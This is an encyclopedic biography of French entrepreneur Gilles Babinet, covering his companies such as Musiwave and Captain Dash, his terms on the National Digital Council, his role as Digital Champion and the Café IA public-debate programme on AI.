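# Gilles Babinet: French digital entrepreneur and public adviser on digital policy

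## The companies he founded

Gilles Babinet, born in Paris in 1967, is a French entrepreneur who has advised the French government and the European Commission on digital policy. He had been starting companies for more than twenty years when he took his first public post. The best known is Musiwave, a mobile-music company that he and its other shareholders sold in 2006. From 2011 to 2012 he was the first president of the National Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique, CNNum), an independent body that advised the government. In June 2012 he became France's Digital Champion, the person an EU member state names to promote digital policy at home and advise the Commission. He returned to the council as vice-president in 2018 and was co-president from 2021 until 2025, when another body replaced it. His next task was to extend Café IA, a programme of local public discussions about AI, across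 the country.

Babinet left school at 15 and passed the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving examination, at 20 as an outside candidate. In 1989, aged 22, he started Escalade Industrie, which did electrical work at height. It had about forty employees within a year, according to Minds, a speakers' agency. Two years later he and Clément Bataille set up Absolut Design, which worked mainly for public transport. Minds credits the firm with design work on the Bordeaux tramway and with the litter bins of the Paris metro. Babinet sold it in early 2000 to the advertising group Euro RSCG, where it became BETC Design. He wanted to work full-time on Musiwave, according to *Gilles Babinet*, a 2012 biography on the website of IW3C2, the body that runs the World Wide Web Conference.

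### Musiwave and the ringtone trade

Musiwave started in February 2000 as Musiwap. Babinet co-founded it with Xavier Filliol, according to *Gilles Babinet*, a profile in Zonebourse's financial database.

From 2002 Musiwave sold short excerpts of artists' own recordings as ringtones, under the trade name Musitones. Some biographies say it was the first company in the world to do this, but they offer no evidence. Phones at the time mostly played polyphonic ringtones, which a chip in the handset synthesised from a file containing only the notes. Because these ringtones used only the composition, their sellers paid the music publisher, while sellers of recorded excerpts had to pay the record company as well.

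The music reached the phone over the operator's own network. GPRS, a data service that operators had added to their second-generation networks, split a file into packets and sent them over the same radio channels as phone calls. In practice it ran at about 40 kilobits a second, so a compressed song of three megabytes took about ten minutes to download. Minds describes the full songs that Musiwave offered over GPRS with Vodafone, the British operator, as "CD quality". That can't be literally true, since an uncompressed four-minute CD track would have taken more than two hours.

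Customers bought from their operator and paid on their phone bill. The operator then paid Musiwave either a percentage of the price or a fixed fee, according to Musiwave's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2006). Musiwave in turn paid the publishers and record companies, also by percentage or fixed fee. Some operators licensed the music themselves, and in those cases Musiwave acted only as a delivery agent and recorded only its own share as revenue. The accounts describe these terms for operators in general and don't list a separate percentage for Vodafone.

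Musiwave had revenue of €21.8 million in the year to June 2005 and paid €11.2 million (51%) of it in royalties. The share must have been higher on music that it licensed itself, because the revenue also included hosting and agency fees on which it owed no royalties. The company made a net loss of €1.3 million. Only a fifth of its revenue came from France, and most of the rest came from other European countries. It employed 172 people, including 33 sound engineers who produced the content.

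Babinet owned only part of Musiwave, so the price of the company is a poor guide to what he earned from it. In February 2002 outside investors bought new shares at €0.20 each, which gave them about 83% of the stock at that point. Openwave's first payment works out at about €15 a share, a very good return for anyone who had bought at €0.20. ANVAR, the French state's innovation agency, also lent Musiwave a total of €570,000 without interest, and the company claimed research tax credits.

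### What Openwave paid, and what Microsoft paid

The buyer was Openwave Systems, a Californian company that sold network software to mobile operators and browsers to phone makers. Faster third-generation networks were arriving, and operators wanted services on them that subscribers would pay for. In Openwave's *Form 10-K/A* (2007), an amended annual report for the year to June 2006, management said it bought Musiwave to help those customers launch such services quickly. Openwave expected Musiwave to bring in $50 million to $55 million of revenue in 2006, according to RCR Wireless News' *Openwave buys Musiwave for $120M*. When the companies announced the deal in September 2005, Babinet said the mobile music market was "exploding".

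Biographies give the price of Musiwave's sale to Openwave as 139 million, some in dollars and some in euros. The figure is in dollars and comes from the announcement of the sale. Converge Digest's *Openwave Acquires Musiwave for Operator-focused Entertainment services* gives the terms as about €99.5 million ($121 million), plus an earn-out of up to €15 million ($18 million), which the sellers would receive only if the company met agreed targets. The $139 million total was therefore a maximum, equal to about €114.5 million. Minds and Babinet's website wrongly give it as €139 million.

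When the deal closed on 13 January 2006, Openwave paid $114.2 million in cash (about €94.3 million), less than it had announced. Openwave's total of $116.6 million includes $2.4 million in transaction costs, mostly fees and transfer taxes. About €10.6 million of the cash went into an escrow account for 18 months to cover possible claims. Openwave had also promised up to €2.3 million to keep certain key employees for 18 months. It paid the full amount, which came to $3.1 million, according to its *Form 10-K* (2007).

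The earn-out depended on Musiwave's results in calendar 2006, and Openwave almost certainly never paid it. Openwave's account of the acquisition lists the retention money but no earn-out. Its half-year figures put Musiwave's 2006 revenue, from the closing onward, at about $31.6 million, far short of the $50 million Openwave had hoped for. Openwave had also said that any earn-out would increase goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. Goodwill on Musiwave fell from $88.4 million in June 2006 to $7.3 million a year later, and a write-off of $81.0 million accounts for the whole change. The best figure for the sale is therefore about $114 million, plus $3 million for the staff who stayed.

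Openwave kept Musiwave for less than two years. It won Musiwave some business, including a contract for full-song downloads with TELUS in Canada and a roll-out on five more Orange networks in Europe. But Musiwave lost $6.4 million after tax in the year to June 2007, before any write-off, and Openwave conceded that "the planned integration did not successfully materialize". Openwave's revenue from its other products had fallen by more than a quarter in a year, and in the spring of 2007 it had sought a buyer for the whole company but received no binding offer. It decided to concentrate on four product lines, none of them music. In June 2007 the board put Musiwave up for sale, and Openwave wrote off $88 million of Musiwave's value.

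Microsoft (2007) announced on 12 November that it was in exclusive talks to buy Musiwave. It planned to combine Musiwave's relationships with record labels, phone makers and operators with products such as Windows Mobile and Zune, its music player. RCR Wireless News' *Microsoft buys Musiwave for 46m* (2007) gives the price as $46 million in cash plus roughly $4 million of net debt. The sale closed on 31 December 2007. Openwave (2008) recorded $41.4 million in cash, $4.6 million that Microsoft placed in escrow for a year, and a $5.9 million note due the following June. The first two amounts make up the reported $46 million. The total of $51.9 million is less than half of what Openwave had paid, so Babinet and his fellow shareholders had sold at a good time.

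### The companies after Musiwave

Babinet did not wait for the resale. He started eYeka and MXP4 in 2006, and was chairman of both.

eYeka ran contests in which brands asked the public for videos, advertising ideas and product concepts. It raised $9 million from the investment firms Ventech and DN Capital. IW3C2 counted 16,000 video authors on the platform; Babinet's website now has 540,000 members and calls the community the largest of its kind in the world. How the company ended, if it has ended, is unclear. Neither his website nor Zonebourse has a sale or a closure.

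MXP4 began with an interactive music format, a recording that listeners could play with, and raised $7 million from Ventech and Sofinnova. It later moved into social games and put a platform called Bopler Games on Facebook. According to Zonebourse, Babinet left MXP4 on 27 December 2013.

Awdio streamed live music from about 150 nightclubs. Sources disagree on Babinet's role: Zonebourse lists him as founder and chairman, while his IW3C2 speaker biography lists him as an investor and non-executive director. The biography seems more likely to be right, since it dates from when the company was active and such biographies seldom understate the speaker's role.

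Digibonus let brands run prize draws, quizzes and photo contests for their followers on Facebook. IW3C2 and Zonebourse instead list DigiCompanion, which organised retail promotions around films and music and raised €2 million from Advent. These may be two names for the same business, since none of the biographies lists both, but none links them either.

After Babinet stepped back from running his other companies, he gave most of his time to Captain Dash. He founded it in November 2009 with Bruno Walther, a former eYeka director, according to Zonebourse's *Bruno Walther*. Walther became chief executive and Babinet was chairman. They wanted to solve a problem that Bertrand Verret, the firm's revenue chief, described in StartUs Magazine's *French Startup Captain Dash Develops Agile Data Visualisation Dashboard*. A marketing director got 30 to 50 reports a month, as spreadsheets, PDFs and slides,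 from systems that did not share data.

The product was a screen, on a phone or a wall, that drew those sources together and kept them up to date. Some of the data came from inside the client company: sales and finance figures from its ERP (the central software in which a large firm keeps its accounts, orders and stock), visits to its website, market research. The rest came from outside. Minds lists weather, air quality, road traffic, school holidays, energy prices, Google search trends, elections and television audiences. A marketing director could set a week's sales beside that week's weather and see whether the two moved together. (Whether the rain had *caused* the bad week was still for the director to work out.)

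Captain Dash began with only social-media and web data. Verret said the firm then learned that clients would not keep using a dashboard without sales and financial figures, so it had to find a way to fetch those from old company systems without disturbing them. Its customers were large companies, and the main users were marketing directors. L'Oréal was the first to use the product internationally. Zonebourse still listed Walther as chief executive in 2024 and gave no closing date, but this is weak evidence that the firm was still trading, because a database can list a dormant company for years.

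Minds credits Babinet with nine companies since 1989 but names only seven. Awdio brings the total to eight, and DigiCompanion would make nine if it was separate from Digibonus. The evidence is stronger for some of these companies than for others.

| Company | Start | Co-founders | Babinet's role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalade Industrie | 1989 | None named | Founder | Biographies only |
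| Absolut Design | 1991 | Clément Bataille | Founder; sold it in 2000 | Biographies only |
| Musiwave | 2000 | Xavier Filliol | Founder and chairman | Audited accounts, stock-market filings, press |
| eYeka | 2006 | Franck Perrier | Founder and chairman | Zonebourse, IW3C2 |
| MXP4 | 2006 | Sylvain Huet, Philippe Ulrich | Founder and chairman | Zonebourse, IW3C2 |
| Awdio | 2007 or 2008 | Vittorio Strigari | Founder, or investor and non-executive director | Zonebourse and IW3C2, which disagree |
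| DigiCompanion | 2006 | None named | Founder or early backer; left in July 2012 | Zonebourse, IW3C2 |
| Digibonus | 2009 | None named | Founder | Biographies only |
| Captain Dash | 2009 | Bruno Walther | Founder and chairman | Zonebourse, IW3C2; trade press on the product |

IW3C2 also lists three small music and fashion ventures, Sawnd.com, Sacaddict and Hypeed. Babinet was an investor and non-executive director in them, so they don't count as companies he founded.

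### Board and advisory seats

Babinet sat on the board of EY, the audit and consulting firm, from 2013 to June 2019, according to his website. Elsewhere he is listed as a member of EY France's strategic advisory board, which would make him an adviser rather than a director with legal duties. He was France's Digital Champion throughout those years. While executive chairman of Captain Dash, he was also a non-executive director of LinkByNet, a cloud-services company, though his biographers give no dates for this role. He has also been on the board of the foundation of EDF, the French electricity company.

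He joined the supervisory board of IDI (Institut de Développement Industriel), a listed French investment company, as an independent member on 26 June 2019, the same month he left EY. Zonebourse still listed him in that role in 2024.

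## First president of the National Digital Council, Digital Champion and think-tank author

Babinet was chairman of Captain Dash when he took his first public post, in April 2011. President Nicolas Sarkozy's government had angered many French internet users with two laws. Hadopi set up an authority to warn and then punish people who shared copyrighted files, and Loppsi, a security law, let officials block some websites. According to *French Digital Council with no representative from Internet users* (2011), by the digital-rights network EDRi, Sarkozy admitted mistakes over both laws but did not intend to amend them. He argued that a permanent body for talking to the digital sector would have helped when the government drafted them.

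### An advisory council of eighteen

Eric Besson, the minister for the digital economy, had asked Pierre Kosciusko-Morizet of the online marketplace PriceMinister to design the National Digital Council. Kosciusko-Morizet delivered his *Rapport relatif à la création du Conseil national du numérique* (2011) in February. It recommended an open assembly of elected members, with seats for parliamentarians, as a deputy later reminded the government in the Assemblée nationale. It also recommended that the government consult the council on every draft text about digital matters and that Parliament receive the council's annual report. The government adopted none of these recommendations.

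The decree of 29 April 2011 created the council as a purely advisory body. According to the Présidence de la République's *Conseil des ministres du 27 avril 2011* (2011), it would give opinions, on request, on draft laws and regulations that might affect the digital economy, and recommend ways to develop that economy. Ministers did not have to ask for its opinion or follow it.

Sarkozy named all 18 members by decree, for two years. They came from equipment makers, telecoms operators, software publishers, online retailers and social networks, the government said in February 2012 in its answer to Socialist deputy Christian Eckert's *Question écrite n° 109335* (written question). They divided their work among three commissions, on growth, networks and civil liberties.

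The members of the National Digital Council elected Babinet as their president on 27 April 2011. EDRi reported the election a week later, and two speakers at a parliamentary hearing in 2013 also confirmed that the members elected the first presidents, for one-year terms (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 53*, 2013). Finastra, a software company that sponsors an art prize Babinet chairs, says in its biography of him that Sarkozy appointed him, which is partly right because Sarkozy chose the members who voted. Oddly, the vote came two days before the date of the decree that created the council and five days before the decree that named its members.

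### A council without users

The council's membership drew immediate complaints. Jérémie Zimmermann of La Quadrature du Net, a French group that campaigns for online freedoms, called the council "one more machine where the citizens are not even represented". A deputy in the Assemblée nationale objected that it had no consumer representatives, elected officials or web-hosting companies, and warned that a council of digital businesses risked conflicts of interest.

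Sarkozy replied that consumers had their own representative bodies. The government gave the same answer in more detail to Jean-Yves Le Déaut's *Question écrite n° 107986*, saying that family associations could speak through one official council, consumer groups through another, and authors and artists through a third. It added that it could change the National Digital Council's membership when the two-year terms ended.

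With this answer, the government conceded most of the argument. It had announced a council that would embody the diversity of the internet, but was now defending a forum whose first purpose was to promote an industry. The council's own writings are better evidence of whether it was independent of the government.

### What the council advised

The council's first opinion, *Réponse à la saisine "Paquet Télécom"*, is dated 23 May 2011 and appeared as a Facebook note. France had until 25 May to write two EU telecoms directives into French law, and Besson's ministry had sent its draft to the council on 5 May.

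One directive required websites to get a user's agreement before storing cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning browser. The draft let browser settings count as agreement. The council approved this and said that users who knew about the cookies and left their browser settings unchanged could also count as having agreed. This amounted to an opt-out, which suited sites that relied on advertising.

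The council also wanted looser rules on data breaches. Under the directive, a telecoms company that lost customers' data had to prove to the CNIL, the French data-protection authority, that it had taken suitable protective measures. The draft required the CNIL to approve those measures and the company to warn customers whether or not the breach had harmed them. The council asked the government to keep to the directive on both points. It also wanted to delete a clause that would have made internet providers warn customers about risks to their privacy, because it thought a list of such risks would frighten people.

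The council was content with the draft's provisions on net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all traffic alike. The draft required operators to disclose how they managed traffic and let the telecoms regulator set a minimum quality of service.

The Conseil national du numérique (2011) delivered its second opinion on 17 June, and it was much more critical. It concerned a draft decree to apply article 18 of the 2004 law on confidence in the digital economy. The decree would have let various authorities act against online content that threatened public order, public health, minors or consumers. An authority would first order the site's publisher to correct the problem. If that failed, it could order the hosting company to remove the content. The company would have at least 72 hours to comply and would face a fine if it refused. Finally, the authority could order internet providers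 to block access. In an emergency it could skip the first two steps, and it never needed a judge's approval.

The council had five days to reply. It recommended that providers block a site only after a judge had heard both sides, and only if Parliament had created the power by statute. It wanted to remove the emergency exception or define it tightly, since an official who cites public order can nearly always claim urgency. The council also thought the fine for hosting companies looked unlawful. In 2004 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, had ruled that a host was liable for leaving up content reported by a third party only if the content was plainly illegal or a judge had ordered its removal. Finally, the digital council warned that the decree would be unenforceable unless France first notified the European Commission.

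The opinion is fair evidence that the council was independent of the government, because members whom Sarkozy had chosen seven weeks earlier told his ministers that their draft broke the law. It doesn't prove that the council was independent of industry, because telecoms operators had seats on it and stood to gain from this advice as much as free-speech campaigners did.

Babinet's biographies list online education, innovation funding and open data as the main subjects of his presidency. There is some support for each:

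- **Online education:** Laure de La Raudière, a centre-right deputy, praised the first council's work on schools at the 2013 hearing.
- **Innovation funding:** In 2011 the council gave opinions on support for "young innovative companies" and on a proposed tax on online advertising.
- **Open data:** In June 2012 the council published a short white paper, which Pierre Chrzanowski (2012), in *French Digital Council view on Open Data*, summarised for an open-government mailing list. It proposed a "right to data" in freedom-of-information law, a national agency to help public bodies publish their data, and an end to the special exemption for cultural data.

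It is mostly unclear what the government did with this advice. It listed the 2011 opinions for Eckert without saying whether it had followed any. The open-data paper reached a different government, because François Hollande had replaced Sarkozy as president in May 2012.

### The end of his term and the 2012 reform

Babinet left the National Digital Council in June 2012, when the new government made him Digital Champion, and Patrick Bertrand succeeded him. On 5 July, after Babinet's departure, the government opened a review of the council's role. The Ministère du Redressement productif's *Le Gouvernement nomme Jean-Baptiste SOUFRON Secrétaire général du Conseil National du Numérique* (2012) announced that Soufron, until then an adviser to Fleur Pellerin, the minister for the digital economy, would run the review.

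As a result, *Décret no 2012-1400 du 13 décembre 2012* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2012) repealed the 2011 decree some months before the first members' two-year terms were due to end.

| | From April 2011 | From December 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The digital economy | Any effect of digital technology on society or the economy |
| Members | 18, for two years | 30, for three years, with equal numbers of women and men |
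| President | The members elected one of their number each year | The President of the Republic appointed one for three years |

The new council also had to publish a yearly work programme and give the public a month to comment on the draft. Two deputies, two senators and five people active in local digital projects joined the members to adopt the programme. Benoît Thieulin, the new council's first president, told the 2013 hearing that the earlier council had not reflected the variety of the digital world well enough.

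La Raudière saw a drawback in the reform. She argued that election by their fellow members had given Babinet and Bertrand an independence from the government that they had used, and asked whether an appointed president would have it. Thieulin answered that a president with a secure three-year term might be no less independent than one who had to seek re-election every year. He added that the council could choose its own subjects and refuse the government's requests. Another deputy was not persuaded, and later asked in the Assemblée nationale whether the government would choose a president less closely tied to a party.

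Both sides had a point, but the council's funding supports La Raudière's view. The minister proposed the members, supplied the secretariat and paid the running costs, which came to only €20,000 in 2012. Thieulin expected less in 2013 and was still waiting for three staff members the council was due to get. The reform addressed the complaint about the council's membership but left the council at least as dependent on the ministry as before.

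### Digital Champion

The Digital Champions began with a letter that José Manuel Barroso, president of the European Commission, sent to the leaders of all member states on 14 February 2012. All Digital's *Barroso asks Member States to appoint a national Digital Champion* (2012) prints it in full. Barroso wrote that a quarter of the EU's population had never used the internet and that 90% of jobs would soon require some digital skill. He asked each government to consider naming a person to help get everyone online, as the United Kingdom had done. Ideally, the champion would be energetic, well known and able to work with industry, schools and charities, and would report to the country's leaders. Barroso and Neelie Kroes, the Commission's vice-president, would follow the champions' progress and share what worked.

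Barroso attached no powers, budget or salary to the post. Each state defined its own champion's role, according to TermCoord, the European Parliament's terminology service. The champions ranged from civil servants to academics and entrepreneurs. FPS Economy's *Digital Champion* records that Belgium renewed its champion's mandate every year. It is unclear whether France paid Babinet or gave him a written brief.

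Babinet almost certainly became Digital Champion in June 2012, not in 2013 as his own website says. Minds dates his appointment by Pellerin to 25 June 2012. The website also contradicts its own date by saying he took the post after 14 months at the council, since 14 months from late April 2011 is late June 2012.

There is little record of what Babinet did as champion. His best-documented act is a statement in Brussels, which the deputy Frédérique Massat quoted at the hearing in February 2013. Babinet had called for France to close the CNIL, saying its "excessive regulation" made it "an enemy of the nation". Thieulin disagreed, saying that people had to be able to trust how others used their data and that weakening the institutions meant to reassure them would not help. Babinet's statement went much further than the 2011 opinion in which the council had only opposed giving the CNIL more to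 approve. It also had little to do with Barroso's aim of getting people online.

The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2021) lists Babinet as Digital Champion at a hearing on 6 May 2021, almost nine years after his appointment in 2012. This is the last official evidence that he held the title. His website still calls him Digital Champion, but it also calls him co-president of a council that no longer exists. It is unclear whether the post of Digital Champion still exists.

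### Reports for the Institut Montaigne

Babinet was already a member of the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank founded by Claude Bébéar of the insurer AXA, while he was president of the council. His report for it, "For a digital New Deal", came out on 26 February 2013, the day of Thieulin's hearing, and the deputy Jeanine Dubié put three of its proposals to him:

- a legal status of "growth company", with simpler and more favourable tax rules;
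- networks of French companies abroad, to help one another compete in foreign markets;
- national specialisation in fields such as ecology, education or health, much as the United States had specialised in social networks and cloud computing.

Thieulin addressed only the first proposal. As an entrepreneur, he thought that companies suffered more from a complicated and constantly changing tax system than from the level of tax. He was open to simplification, but doubted that the digital sector should have separate rules for problems that other sectors shared. His council was only advisory, so he could not commit the government. None of the three proposals can be shown to have become policy.

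In April 2015 the institute published a report on big data and connected objects (everyday devices that send data over the internet), from a task force that Babinet co-chaired. The report's aim was regulation that would protect the public while letting the digital economy grow. Its effect on policy is also unclear. Babinet later contributed to reports on universities (2017), social protection (2018), 5G (2019) and young people's use of the internet (2020), though his role on the 5G report was to supervise four other writers.

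### The eCAC40

Babinet turned from public policy to company performance with the eCAC40, a yearly ranking published with the business newspaper Les Echos. It compares the digital maturity of the companies in the CAC 40, the main index of the Paris stock exchange. Gilles Babinet's website calls him its founder and gives five criteria for his method of rating companies:

1. people and governance;
2. ecosystems, partnerships and business models;
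3. technology;
4. user interface, user experience and business models;
5. cybersecurity and resilience.

Business models appear under two headings, so a company with a strong one may gain twice. The website gives no weights, so readers cannot tell how far a good app offsets poor security. Babinet also advises the chief executives of several Fortune 500 companies, so he sells advice on the subject he grades. This is common among consultants, but it is a reason to publish the full scoring method.

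## Return to the council, Café IA and present roles

Babinet returned to the National Digital Council in 2018, six years after leaving it, as vice-president under Salwa Toko. In February 2021 he became co-president with Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, chief executive of the bank Crédit du Nord. The council, which had once drawn its members only from digital businesses, now had four parliamentarians and 17 members whom the prime minister had appointed for two years. Its members included philosophers, sociologists, psychologists and linguists as well as company directors.

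### A step to one side

On 6 May 2021 the two co-presidents appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into digital sovereignty, broadly a country's control over the technology it depends on. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, Mercadal-Delasalles began by warning that the council would not directly address that subject or platform regulation, for which the state already had experts. For two years it would instead take a "pas de côté" (a step to one side) from the rush to deploy digital tools, and study how those tools were changing people's relations with knowledge, truth, institutions, society and the living world.

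Philippe Latombe, the deputy who led the inquiry, asked whether the council would therefore stay out of debates such as the one over facial recognition in public places. Mercadal-Delasalles said the council had no plans to comment on topical questions but would do so if the government asked.

This was very different from Babinet's first presidency, when the council gave opinions on draft laws and decrees. Anyone could check later whether the government had followed those opinions. The new programme could not be judged that way, because its success depended on whether people read the council's booklets and came to its meetings.

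Babinet supported the plan. He expected digital technology to matter at least as much as electricity had, and complained that at every presidential election he met politicians who doubted that a technological revolution was under way. He argued that rapid technical change uproots people in time as migration uproots them in space. Migrants settle more easily when they share cultural references with the people around them, and he thought the public likewise needed a common culture to cope with technical change. Café IA later grew out of much the same idea.

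Mercadal-Delasalles thought the digital divide was mainly one of class. She cited Dominique Pasquier, a sociologist on the council, who had found that managers' children used digital tools to learn while poorer children often used them in ways that taught them little. She wanted schools to start explaining the tools at primary level.

Latombe still pressed them on sovereignty, and their answers differed slightly. Babinet spoke for himself, because the council had taken no position. He said that in the short term France should weigh a tool's benefits against its risks, and that everyone should be free to use the largest cloud companies' services. His example was the Health Data Hub, which pools French health data for research and at the time used Microsoft's cloud. He disagreed with the usual position of the CNIL and of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, but accepted that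 intelligence services might exploit such data and that this problem needed an answer.

For the long term, he wanted a strong policy on industry, microprocessors, cybersecurity and education. He also proposed a European defence force independent of NATO, with its own large cyber arm, and research funding modelled on DARPA, the American military research agency.

For Mercadal-Delasalles, sovereignty began with the individual, who had to understand digital tools well enough to make free choices. She also said that a company or country gives up its sovereignty when it hands its vital functions to others. It should spread its dependence among several suppliers, as a bank's customer spreads investments, and keep enough knowledge to build the systems itself one day. She counted data among the vital elements of a society. By that standard, a national store of health data is poorly suited to a single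 American supplier, which makes her position hard to reconcile with Babinet's.

Babinet and Mercadal-Delasalles both opposed legal personality for AI, which would make a system legally answerable for its actions. Babinet found the debate irritating and attributed it to fear of the technology. Mercadal-Delasalles argued that legal personality would let the people behind each system escape responsibility.

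### What the council published

Mercadal-Delasalles had told the inquiry that the Conseil national du numérique might take its ideas to the regions. The council then held debates across France for more than a year and used them, along with research literature and interviews, in a book in which it called for a shared digital culture. The book's first lesson is to listen before deploying anything. It describes a widespread feeling that nobody has a real say over technology that reaches into the most private parts of life.

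The Conseil national du numérique's later publication *IA : la voie citoyenne* ("AI: the citizens' way") applied the same concern to AI. It came out of a morning of discussion that the council held on 7 February 2025 with the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an assembly of unions, employers and associations. The discussion took place three days before the international AI Action Summit in Paris (CESE, *IA : la voie citoyenne*, 2025).

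The first debate was about AI in public administration. Participants reviewed the citizens' conventions on AI that Paris and Rennes had held, heard from an association about people affected by automated decisions, and discussed how to make public algorithms transparent. The second covered AI's effect on work and how employers and unions should negotiate over it.

In April 2025 the council published a report on France's digital advisers, who help the public with digital tools. The report, which also covered the roll-out of Café IA, called them "maintainers of the modern world", according to a newsletter from ANCT, the state agency for regional development.

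None of these publications is known to have changed a law. The council influenced policy most clearly through a government committee that Babinet also sat on.

### The generative AI committee

The government had set up the committee in September 2023 to advise it on generative AI. Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion chaired it, and Babinet was a member. Its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France"), reached President Emmanuel Macron in March 2024 with 25 recommendations. A week later, on 20 March, Babinet presented "our report" to Paris city councillors and described arguments inside the committee. The Ville de Paris record, *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024), lists him as vice-president of the National Digital Council, a title that was three years out of date.

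He told the councillors that these were the main recommendations:

- a nationwide public debate on AI, which was the first of the 25 and came from the National Digital Council;
- more training, and an observatory to track which uses of AI at work turn out well and which badly;
- central direction of the state's digital systems, with common rules for data, a strong digital identity and an end to what he called the mess in its data centres and cloud services;
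- a fund of €10 billion in the short term and €25 billion in the medium term, followed by permanent financing for AI.

Babinet wanted that permanent money to come from pension funds. He said the four countries with the highest investment in the digital economy (the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Israel) all had them, while France invested a quarter as much per citizen as the United States. The United States also has about five times as many people, so its total was twenty times larger. The committee hesitated for a long time for fear that critics would call its members heartless free-marketeers, and Babinet said he had fought to keep the proposal in. He did not expect parliament to adopt it soon after the fight over pension reform, but he wanted the debate to start.

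His figures show how far behind France was, but they only weakly support the remedy, because four countries are a small sample and they differ from France in many ways besides their pensions.

*IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"), a counter-report that took its title from the committee's own report, argued that the committee had missed its chance to examine the risks of AI. Babinet's account to the city councillors partly supports this criticism. He mentioned that some experts, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, were calling for a moratorium, and that others thought the idea absurd. He called himself "rather optimistic" but said that nobody could yet tell which side was right. In the meantime, he wanted to start building systems of regulation and to help as many people as possible understand the technology.

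He was more specific about social risks. He said that translators and graphic designers were already losing work in the United States, and that the French state was about to adopt systems whose decisions it would struggle to explain. He pointed out that much simpler systems, such as speed cameras and the university admissions platform Parcoursup, had already caused anger. The criticism that the committee ignored risk is therefore too broad. That criticism is stronger when applied to the dangers that worried Bengio and Hinton, since none of the measures Babinet singled out would test powerful models or limit their development.

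Babinet also told the councillors that he had reservations about the EU's forthcoming AI Act and found it absurd to classify models by tokens, the fragments of text on which developers train them. In fact, the law's main threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models is the amount of computation used in training, though regulators may also consider the size of the training data, among other criteria.

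The councillors were more concerned about jobs. Émile Meunier, a Green, feared that the city would use AI to cut staff instead of using the time saved to improve services. Babinet replied that the purpose of a public service was to provide the service, and that employment came second. He preferred the Scandinavian approach, in which people leave jobs that are no longer needed and receive support until they find others. He doubted that public employment would shrink much, because adapting to climate change would take so many people.

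Marek Kurek, who sat on a city advisory body of European residents, objected that a job gives a person independence and that someone living on state support depends entirely on an institution. He was surprised that the council left out the human side. The criticism was odd, since the council had spent three years focused almost entirely on that subject, but it was a fair response to what Babinet had just said.

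### Café IA

The government soon adopted the committee's first recommendation. In May 2024 Macron announced a budget of €10 million for the National Digital Council to organise debates and "cafés" about AI throughout France (Euronews, 2024). The council had already proposed the programme, since Babinet described Café IA by name to the Paris councillors in March. Because of the May announcement, some accounts trace it to Macron instead. Dujardin, in *Organiser un Café IA en milieu scolaire*, writes that the council took it on at the president's request in May 2024, with science and philosophy cafés as its models.

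He said the idea came from about a hundred debates the council organised around the country. He led three himself in the summer of 2023 while on holiday in the Vaucluse and the Drôme, going from village to village, sometimes with help from the town hall. People told him they were afraid of losing their jobs or their autonomy, of an Orwellian state and of damage to the environment. Babinet thought these fears were largely fantasy. He said that when the council's speakers explained how the technology worked and what it could do, people thanked them and said they would see things differently. Because people who dislike a talk seldom stay to say so, these reactions are encouraging but weak evidence that the debates changed people's views.

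Babinet said he was attached to the word "café" because it meant going to where people already were. The council would approach local groups that already had an audience, such as pensioners' associations, teachers, professional bodies or computer clubs, and offer them a catalogue of formats to adapt, rather than run most sessions itself. It could also bring in an expert from elsewhere and handle the travel. He hoped the group would then continue on its own.

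A session lasts 45 to 90 minutes, according to Dujardin, who is responsible for AI at the state's agriculture office in Brittany and wrote her guide for schools. Participants need no expertise. The host opens with a question or a short piece of material, such as a video extract, and invites people to react. In its guide for school staff, the Académie de Paris, the capital's education authority, tells hosts to draw out questions, fears and wishes about AI in teaching, and to leave the answers to expert trainers, who come later.

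This differs from the village debates, where, by Babinet's account, the explanation changed people's minds. A session that only collects fears could leave people as worried as when they arrived, unless somebody comes back with the answers.

The Conseil national du numérique's *Comment organiser des Cafés IA grand public ?* includes advice for hosts from Nicolas Roussel. He recommends taking a free online course first and then running sessions repeatedly, since the host learns from each one. He also suggests holding some sessions behind closed doors so that people can speak without fear of judgment.

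Part of the money comes through ANCT, which, according to another of its newsletters, was paying for 1,000 AI kits in early 2026. Coordinators would get theirs first, then digital advisers who had taken a course in hosting a Café IA, then any other advisers who wanted one. The programme therefore relies heavily on staff the state already supports for other work, which makes a modest budget go further. Macron announced the €10 million at the same time as €400 million for AI at nine universities.

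By 2025 the government was presenting wider use of AI as the third phase of its national strategy, after research and the economy. *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (Gouvernement français, 2025) commits the government to supporting the public so that AI does not create a new digital divide. But it is unclear how many people Café IA was meant to reach, how many have attended, or whether anyone has independently measured what they learned.

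Babinet said in Paris that 4% of Finns had taken Elements of AI, a free online course. He said the French equivalent, Objectif IA, which he had helped start while at the Institut Montaigne, had reached about 0.5% of the population. That is roughly 340,000 people. At twenty people a session, Café IA would need 17,000 sessions to reach as many, and €10 million would allow a little under €600 per session. That is feasible with unpaid hosts and borrowed rooms, but it would require a very large network of both.

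### The "Swiss army"

Babinet wanted Café IA to lead to more than discussion. In March 2024 he told the Paris councillors that France needed "a sort of Swiss army" of ordinary citizens to govern the algorithms that public bodies use, and perhaps to design them. He feared that people would otherwise face a technocracy. His model was Taiwan, where the digital minister Audrey Tang was trying to involve citizens in this way. Kurek disputed the example, saying that Taiwan collected biometric data at its borders and controlled its population in ways that France did not.

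On 4 June 2025, Babinet spoke to the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee at a hearing on digital threats to democracy (*Compte rendu n° 69*, 2025). He said Café IA's long-term aim was to create a body of citizens, between the government and the population, who would act as lookouts for democracy. They would decide which online content was foreign interference. He argued that if ministers or a government agency did this, people in France and abroad would accuse them of interfering themselves, so only citizens could do it in a way the public would accept as impartial.

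Babinet had identified a real difficulty, but Café IA is far from solving it. Switzerland trains its citizen soldiers and makes most of them serve, whereas people come to a Café IA by choice and leave after about an hour. Babinet did not explain who would select the lookouts or what would stop a political party or foreign state from getting its own supporters chosen.

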